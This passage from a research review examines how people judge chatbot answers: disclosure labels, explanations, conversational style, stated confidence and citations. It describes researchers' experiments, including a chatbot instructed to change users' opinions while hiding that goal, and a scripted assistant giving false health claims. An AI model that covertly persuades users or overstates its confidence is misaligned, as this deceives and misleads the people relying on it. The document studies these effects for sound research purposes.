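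- **No disclosure:** participants saw an ordinary chat window.
- **AI label:** before the chat, participants saw a card for at least ten seconds saying that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this during the chat.
- **AI label plus intent:** the card also said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had orders to hide its goal. The banner repeated that it was there to change the user's opinion.

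| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label plus intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Recalled the disclosure correctly | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's factual claims per message | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.04 |

After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the AI label changed how far their opinions shifted by 0.06 points (90 per cent confidence interval, −1.97 to 2.08). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any effect within 3.7 points of zero as negligible, so this result is better evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant difference alone would be. Disclosing the chatbot's intent as well reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95 per cent interval, 4.40 to 9.26). Among people who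 took in the disclosure, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points.

The chatbot behaved much the same in all three arms. Its server never received information about which disclosure a participant had seen, and the length of its messages did not differ significantly. Users who knew the chatbot's intent wrote slightly more messages than those with no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0) and were about twice as likely to use a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced". They also reported arguing back more in their heads. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier.

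The plain label probably failed because at least 98 per cent of participants in every arm, including those who saw no label, already knew they had talked to an AI. They did not already know about the chatbot's hidden instructions. But the experiment can't separate the effect of learning that the chatbot was trying to persuade them from the effect of learning that it had been instructed to conceal this. A campaign that openly announced its purpose might lose less influence than this chatbot did.

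Knowing the chatbot's intent also made people resist claims that were mostly true. An automated fact-check rated 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims as accurate. Some resistance is reasonable, because true facts can mislead when they are chosen to support one side. However, the experiment did not test whether people got better at spotting the false claims. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would close the chat as soon as they read the warning, and others might stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

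### What European law requires

European Union law now requires chatbots to give roughly the same information as the plain AI label. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

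This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. It did not change the chatbot duty, as Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* explains. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

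The Commission says the rules are meant to reduce deception and manipulation. A notice could well prevent deception where people would otherwise think they were writing to a human, for example in a customer service chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment provides little evidence about such cases, because almost all its participants recognised the AI anyway. It does suggest that the notice gives people little protection against persuasion by a chatbot when they already know it is one.

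Article 50(1) does not require disclosure of whom a chatbot represents or what it is designed to persuade users to believe, although the Act separately bans some manipulative systems. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but require political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. They argue that any such disclosure for chatbots should be legally binding and open to audit, because a campaign could lie about its chatbot's purpose.

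## Which features of an answer make it seem reliable?

To decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer, a user can check it elsewhere or judge it by features such as how easy it is to read, how long it is, what reasons it gives and how friendly it sounds. A feature that readers use to infer reliability is called a cue.

Judging an answer by its features can be sensible, because checking takes time. Suppose looking something up takes five minutes and acting on a wrong answer wastes thirty. If a fifth of the chatbot's answers are wrong, acting on an unchecked answer wastes six minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. If only a tenth of the answers with some feature are wrong, acting on one of them unchecked wastes three minutes on average, so it is better to skip the check. But this works only if answers with that feature really are wrong less often.

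### When a cue is informative

A cue is a reason to believe an answer only if it is commoner in right answers than in wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much commoner:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue

Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after the reader has seen the cue. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, so the odds are 4 to 1, and the cue is a detailed explanation. In each row below, 60 per cent of the right answers (48 of 80) include one.

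| Wrong answers with a detailed explanation | Likelihood ratio | Detailed answers that are right | Chance that a detailed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| 18 of 20 (90%) | 0.67 | 48 of 66 | 73% |

A detailed explanation should make a reader more confident only in the top row. In the middle row it should make no difference, and in the bottom row it should make her less confident.

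Even an informative cue may not change which answers a user should accept. In the top row, the answers without a detailed explanation are still right 70 per cent of the time (32 of 46), so someone who would get half the questions right by herself should accept those too if she can't check them. If she can check some answers, the cue helps her choose which ones. Checking those 46 would catch 14 of the 20 errors, compared with about nine if she checked 46 at random.

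### Text that is easy to read

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information processing fluency. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to process, for example because it is familiar, plainly worded or clearly printed. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies this finding to chatbots. When good prose took effort, it helped readers tell which writers had taken care. An LLM produces good prose easily, whether or not the content is true. If 99 per cent of its right answers and 98 per cent of its wrong ones read smoothly, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, so a reader who still treats smoothness as a sign of care is relying on a cue that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

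In an experiment with 81 people, fluent hallucinations got an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), so participants failed to tell the two apart. The experiment doesn't show that fluency was the cause, since people who know little about a subject might do just as badly with clumsy text. A better test would compare smooth and awkward versions of the same false answer. The effect of fluency on belief in short statements is well supported, but its importance for chatbot answers is still partly an assumption. Fluency also can't explain much about why a user believes one chatbot answer and doubts the next, because nearly all of them read smoothly.

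Style can also make true content less believable. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar asked 203 adults to rate true and false mock social media posts, with and without a clickbait style. The style lowered belief in the posts, and more so for the accurate ones. Vijaykumar varied style and accuracy separately, so clickbait was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, but on real social media it may be a sign that a post is inaccurate. The same caution applies to most experiments on cues. They show that people respond to a feature, but researchers make the feature uninformative when they spread it evenly over right and wrong answers. People may be applying a habit that works fairly well elsewhere.

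### Beliefs about machines

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State University, has a broader account of cues that includes the interface as well as the text. He argues that features of an interface bring to mind heuristics, or rules of thumb, that people use to judge information without examining it closely. The two that matter most for AI are the positive machine heuristic, which is the belief that machines are accurate and objective, and the negative machine heuristic, which is the belief that they are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A person can hold both beliefs, and the task and the interface influence which one affects her trust.

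In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults social media posts that an AI or a human fact-checker had supposedly assessed. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted the two about equally. Participants thought AI was good at noticing telltale wording in a post, and humans better at piecing together evidence from several sources. Their trust also depended on how strongly the interface evoked the positive machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that favors machines.

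### A conversational manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people trust false information more when the chatbot giving it seems less like a machine. They told 477 US adults that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a set of samples, and it replied with false health information. Liao told McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that the assistant claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

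Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the two versions of the assistant used in the experiment, one highly conversational and one plainer. The conversational version referred back to details from the start of the chat, added greetings and small talk, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if typing. The plainer version did none of this, though both followed a script.

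Liao and Sundar combined each version with four verification conditions, making eight groups. Some participants had no way to check the information, some saw only a cue about checking, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The two press accounts disagree about the cue. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a verification button that did not work.

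In one study, people found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when the claims were absurd. The conversational style weakened the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to see machines as cold and mechanical, and people who saw the assistant as less cold and mechanical trusted it more. The style did not make them think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

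Because Liao and Sundar assigned the styles at random, the difference in trust between the two versions is good evidence that the manner of the conversation matters. The evidence for why it matters is weaker, because they did not assign people's beliefs about machines at random. Something else, such as enjoying the chat, could have made the assistant seem less mechanical and also made people trust it. The experiment also can't show whether the small talk, the memory or the typing contributed most to the difference. Small talk probably also makes a chatbot seem warmer, which has its own effects.

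Every claim that Liao and Sundar studied was false, so any increase in trust was harmful. A conversational manner may well raise trust in true answers too. Developers usually set a chatbot's manner for all its answers, so a conversational manner should be about as likely in a true answer as in a false one, which means its likelihood ratio is close to one.

The cue alone made almost no difference to trust, which fell only among the people who clicked to verify. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 did, and they may have differed from the others from the start. Someone who already doubts that ginger works better than chemotherapy has more reason to click, and would have reported less trust even without the button. In the forced-check condition, random assignment decided who had to click, so comparing everyone in that condition with everyone who had no way to check would give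 the best estimate of the effect of checking. Even that comparison would reveal little about how checking affects trust in general, because the assistant's claims could only fail the check, and a good verification tool should also raise trust in correct answers.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) provide the most thorough evidence on length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They compared how confident a model was in its answers with how confident people were after reading its explanations.

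For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option relative to the other three. For short trivia answers, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. To measure human confidence, 301 participants each judged 40 answers. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence score, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

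In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the judgments into M groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |average confidence in group m − share of right answers in group m|

where the sum runs over the M groups, nₘ is the number of judgments in group m and N is the total. They measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

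| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Discrimination of model confidence | Discrimination of human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (mini version), short answers | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Human confidence was worse than model confidence on both measures for all three models. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. Self-rated expertise made little difference. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had a calibration error of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 29.2 for the rest.

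A reader who sorts answers into "sounds right" and "sounds doubtful" would have a discrimination score of 0.59 if she put 59 per cent of the right answers and 41 per cent of the wrong ones in the first group, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the answers that sound right to her would be correct, as would 74 per cent of the doubtful ones. With a score of 0.75, roughly that of the models' own confidence, the figures would be 92 and 57 per cent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that the text did not convey to readers.

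The calibration gap may come partly from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions fairly evenly over the model's range of confidence, so the set probably contained more hard questions than an ordinary sample. A participant who knew how often the model is usually right would therefore have looked overconfident. This doesn't explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on whether people gave more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

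In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had varied in stated confidence and length. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and the text was long, short or limited to that one statement. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short explanations, and least confident in bare statements. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they had the same effect. For short explanations and bare statements, the ratio was more than 100. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare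 statements, with moderate evidence of no difference.

The effect of length is well supported, since it appeared with three models and two kinds of question. But the longer explanations also contained more reasons, and the experiment doesn't show that padding an answer with irrelevant words would have the same effect. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge those reasons, though, and a specialist might have got more out of them.

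### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The models' statements of confidence strongly affected readers, but in the second experiment they were unrelated to the models' actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if the two matched. They set two thresholds for the model's probability, so that "not sure" went with low values, "somewhat sure" with middle ones and "sure" with high ones. Then they kept only the judgments in which a participant happened to have seen the matching wording.

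In this selection, human confidence was better calibrated than with the default explanations, and it better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models. This is a simulation that compares different groups of people, since nobody used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. The selection also required access to the model's probabilities.

After each multiple-choice question, participants also chose an option themselves. Matching the wording helped them tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own choices more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those same questions.

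Steyvers and colleagues offer a possible reason why a model's default explanations sound more confident than its probabilities justify. Once the model has written "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, even if C was only slightly more probable than B.

### The presence of an explanation

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the mere presence of an explanation influences people. But if a model can write a plausible case for whatever answer it gives, having an explanation should be very weak evidence that the answer is reliable.

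In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a class. A quarter saw only a prediction by GPT-4o, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 judgments and learned the correct answer after every one.

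The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the AI. Contrary to Marusich and colleagues' prediction, the neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have had less effect. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length. This supports the idea that having an explanation increases reliance, but not the common assumption that more persuasive writing increases it further.

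Reliance grew on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, an increase of five percentage points on both would raise a person's accuracy by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The null result therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Marusich and colleagues also had not planned the comparison between right and wrong predictions in advance, so it needs repeating.

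*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which exactly half of the AI's answers were correct. The experiment measured false trust, the percentage of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. Someone who believed every answer would score 50 per cent, and someone who guessed would score 50 per cent on average. People judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation covered both the strengths and weaknesses of the answer.

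False trust depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on the reader. A reader who believes 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones has a false trust of 43 per cent in this experiment, but would have 16 per cent with an AI that is right four times in five. The level measured here therefore shouldn't be applied to everyday chatbot use, though the comparison between types of explanation might still hold.

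*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affected two LLMs judging forecasts of a household's electricity use. Placebo text, which looks like an explanation but has no useful content, raised the LLMs' confidence. This suggests that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The real explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The result is a good reason to run the same test on people, but it isn't evidence about them.

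There is less evidence about other features. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports that people chose which of two answers to the same question they found more trustworthy. One answer was objectively better, but many people preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Two such answers can differ in many ways at once, so this is weaker evidence about clarity or practical detail than an experiment that changes only one feature. Technical vocabulary, headings or bullet points could plausibly make a chatbot's answer more believable, but none of these experiments isolates their effect.

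Explanations can also help people decide what to delegate to an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and people's judgment of their own abilities, cites experiments by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped when they made clear how the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own. This fits the result for merits and demerits. A model can argue for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, but if it also has to list the weaknesses, those of a wrong answer may turn out to be worse.

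## Do stated uncertainty and cited sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A chatbot can tell readers how sure it is of an answer or cite a source for it. Either cue helps them only if it differs between right and wrong answers and they interpret it correctly. For example, even an accurate weather forecaster who says "70 per cent chance of rain" is of little use to listeners who think it will rain over 70 per cent of the city.

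Users normally can't see the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues found so informative, but they can ask the model how confident it is.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

To test such statements, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers scored each model with the Brier score:

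Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says "25 per cent" every time scores 0.1875 on average. Someone who gets 70 per cent right but always claims certainty scores 0.30, which is worse.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak baseline.

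The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but accuracy alone doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score of 0.103. The model got 82.7 per cent of the questions right, and if it had given 82.7 per cent as its confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. Lower scores are better, so it must have been more confident, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones. But a model can achieve this just by giving 25 per cent as its confidence on questions about kiosks and 95 per cent on arithmetic. Chatbot users more often need to know which of several similar answers is wrong, which is harder to tell.

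Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, compared stated confidence with accuracy on newer models. Each model answered 102 simple questions about charts and tables shown as images:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9 | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8 | 84.3% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6 | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9 | 96.1% |
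| Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7 | 94.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro sounded equally sure, but Gemini made over five times as many mistakes. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but sounded less sure. So users can't assume that "98 per cent" means the same thing from different models.

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on an easy task doesn't show how well it will match on a hard one. Sánchez also gave six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The models got 83 to 89 per cent right when the folder held only relevant documents, and 68 to 81 per cent when it also held irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. A model that always gives its confidence as 98 per cent will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on difficult ones.

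*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88 per cent and their accuracy was 79 per cent. Their confidence was too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. Psychologists have long known of this hard-easy effect in people. One explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than accuracy does.

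Tests can differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built one where only the difficulty changes. They gave each model a person's sex and a minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables gave the real chance. When the guess had to be within a year, the models stated a 34.2 per cent chance of success, but the real chance was 9.6 per cent. Across all the margins, the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were close to calibrated (53.5 per cent stated, 54.2 per cent real). The other models were overconfident (66.5 per cent stated, 52.8 per cent real).

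These are averages, and a user deciding whether to accept an answer needs discrimination more than calibration. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination for two models on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence scored 0.96 and Claude Sonnet 5's scored 0.94 on the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read models' explanations in the earlier experiments scored about 0.59, although the models and questions were different. The new figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, respectively. Still, they suggest that asking a model for its confidence as a number can produce useful information that the answer doesn't convey.

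A chatbot's confidence rating depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a rating, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong instead of right. The rewording moved the ratings of between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers across a threshold of 80 per cent. Asking the original question again was a worse check than asking for a confidence rating. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further attempts, and Claude repeated two of its eight.

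Forecasts were worse at separating successes from failures on problems where nobody knew the answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. It forecast its chance on each, then tried the 87 that remained after an audit. Its forecasts scored 0.71 on the same scale. Leaving out the conjectures it rated as hopeless probably made the rest harder to rank.

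*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro assess other texts, their judgments fit their stated confidence better than earlier models' judgments did. That removes one source of confusion, but a judgment can fit a model's stated confidence and still be wrong.

### How readers interpret words of doubt

Chatbots more often express doubt in words than in numbers, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88 per cent for "I'm sure it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean nearly the same thing. Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25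 judgments per phrase, so some of the 16-point gap between those two phrases may be due to chance.

Hedges have a much smaller effect when they come with a full answer. In a September 2023 experiment, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right half the time. For two groups, half of the engine's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

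| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. People who saw first-person hedges still did no better than people without the AI. Of those without the AI, 93 per cent searched the web for themselves, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

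The experiment wasn't designed to show whether first-person hedges help people spot wrong answers, because the researchers put hedges on right and wrong answers alike. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6 per cent) as on the hedged ones (75.7 per cent). The hedges seem to have made them warier of the AI in general, which helped because the AI was wrong half the time. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same wariness could lower their accuracy.

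Readers also interpret hedges differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Each participant saw difficult geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did the task in both languages, so differences between individuals can't explain the results.

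People relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whichever kind of phrase the answers contained, including hedges. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so "I think" may be a weaker sign of doubt in Japanese. GPT-4o, the strongest model that Rathi and colleagues tested, also hedged often in Japanese: 59 per cent of its answers contained a hedge when the researchers prompted it to say how sure it was. These hedges may protect Japanese users less than a developer would expect, because the users discount them.

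Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on an answer that was confidently worded and wrong. They multiplied the share of confident wording that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confidently worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
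| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row covers only confidently worded answers and doesn't account for how often a model produces them. It leaves out hedged wrong answers, which Japanese readers are more likely to accept. The languages might therefore rank differently if all answers were included. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely indicate how certain their answers are unless prompted to, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. If a chatbot hedges only occasionally, users may assume that every statement without a hedge is certain. Developers score and train models in ways that do little to encourage more frequent hedging.

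### Confidence labels and source icons

Developers can also show confidence outside the text, for example as a label or percentage under the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such factuality indicators, design features that help users judge whether an answer is true. They began by interviewing eight American chatbot users, all under 30, in March 2025.

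All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took "85 per cent confident" as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought that 85 per cent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 per cent of it came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports similar confusion in another experiment, on medical questions, where one participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could mislead someone who thinks it means the answer has been checked.

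In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. For health advice, 79 per cent said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 77 per cent for legal matters and 59 per cent for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources it provided. Most (94.7 per cent) said they checked answers some of the time, while 3.9 per cent said they never did and 1.4 per cent always did. Only 10 per cent thought chatbots gave them very much of the information they needed to judge an answer.

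The experiment followed in June 2025, with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. For example, the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Below or within the answer, the participant saw one of the following:

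- nothing extra
- a label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, together with wording that expressed high or low confidence

People rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Before participants learned whether the answers were right, the indicators made only small differences to their trust. Trust was highest with the plain confidence labels and the source icons, and lowest with the percentages, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the results for each kind of confidence indicator combine its high and low versions, and only the source icons had no low version to reduce their average.

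People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it 3.62. Right answers were also rated 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The level of confidence shown therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. The indicator's effect was about the same for right and wrong answers.

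Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the indicators disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The indicators could still be useful, because people need them before they know whether an answer is right.

The experiment can't show whether an accurate label would help. Warren and colleagues used every combination of high or low confidence and right or wrong answers, so the label contained no information about correctness. Participants also had nothing to decide and no working links to click, which may have given them little reason to pay attention to the indicators.

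Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a chatbot showed high confidence in a wrong answer than when it showed low confidence in a right one, and they recommend that chatbots err on the side of caution. One interviewee said of a confident mistake, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Part of the larger fall may have occurred because people who saw a high-confidence indicator tended to start with a better opinion of the chatbot, which left more room for their trust to drop.

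### Citations that exist, are relevant or support the claim

A citation gives the reader something to check, so she doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's own account of how reliable it is. But the cited page may not exist, may be about something else, or may be about the right subject and still not support the claim. For example, a chatbot might say that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and link to a real reference page on Brazil's population, whose figures would show that the claim is false. A reader may be able to judge from the address whether a page is relevant, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

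Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether the relevance of citations affects readers' trust. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw one or five numbered citations. Some of those who saw citations got links from a Google search for pages related to the answer. The rest got links picked at random from other participants' questions, so someone asking about the moon might get a page about tax.

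People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Random citations could raise trust partly because people seldom looked at them. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1 per cent) checked at least one, but people checked citations on only 9.8 per cent of answers that had them. Ding and colleagues used mouse activity to track checking. Hovering over a citation showed its address, so some of these people may never have opened the page. People who checked also trusted the answer less, but their doubt may have come before the checking, as it may have for the people who chose to click in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

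Even the relevant citations did not necessarily support the answers, because the researchers' software found them after the chatbot had written its answer. The experiment therefore shows that a citation can raise trust by its mere presence, but not whether good citations help people reject wrong answers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the study, 308 people received difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each reply included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

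| Shown with Theta's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations without sources made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only in the two rows with sources. The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

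The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, and people got 52.6 per cent of the questions right with sources only and 51.5 per cent with sources and an explanation. If they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would have got 65.1 per cent with sources only and 68.5 per cent with both. Adding an explanation makes people accept more wrong answers, but a more accurate AI gives fewer wrong answers.

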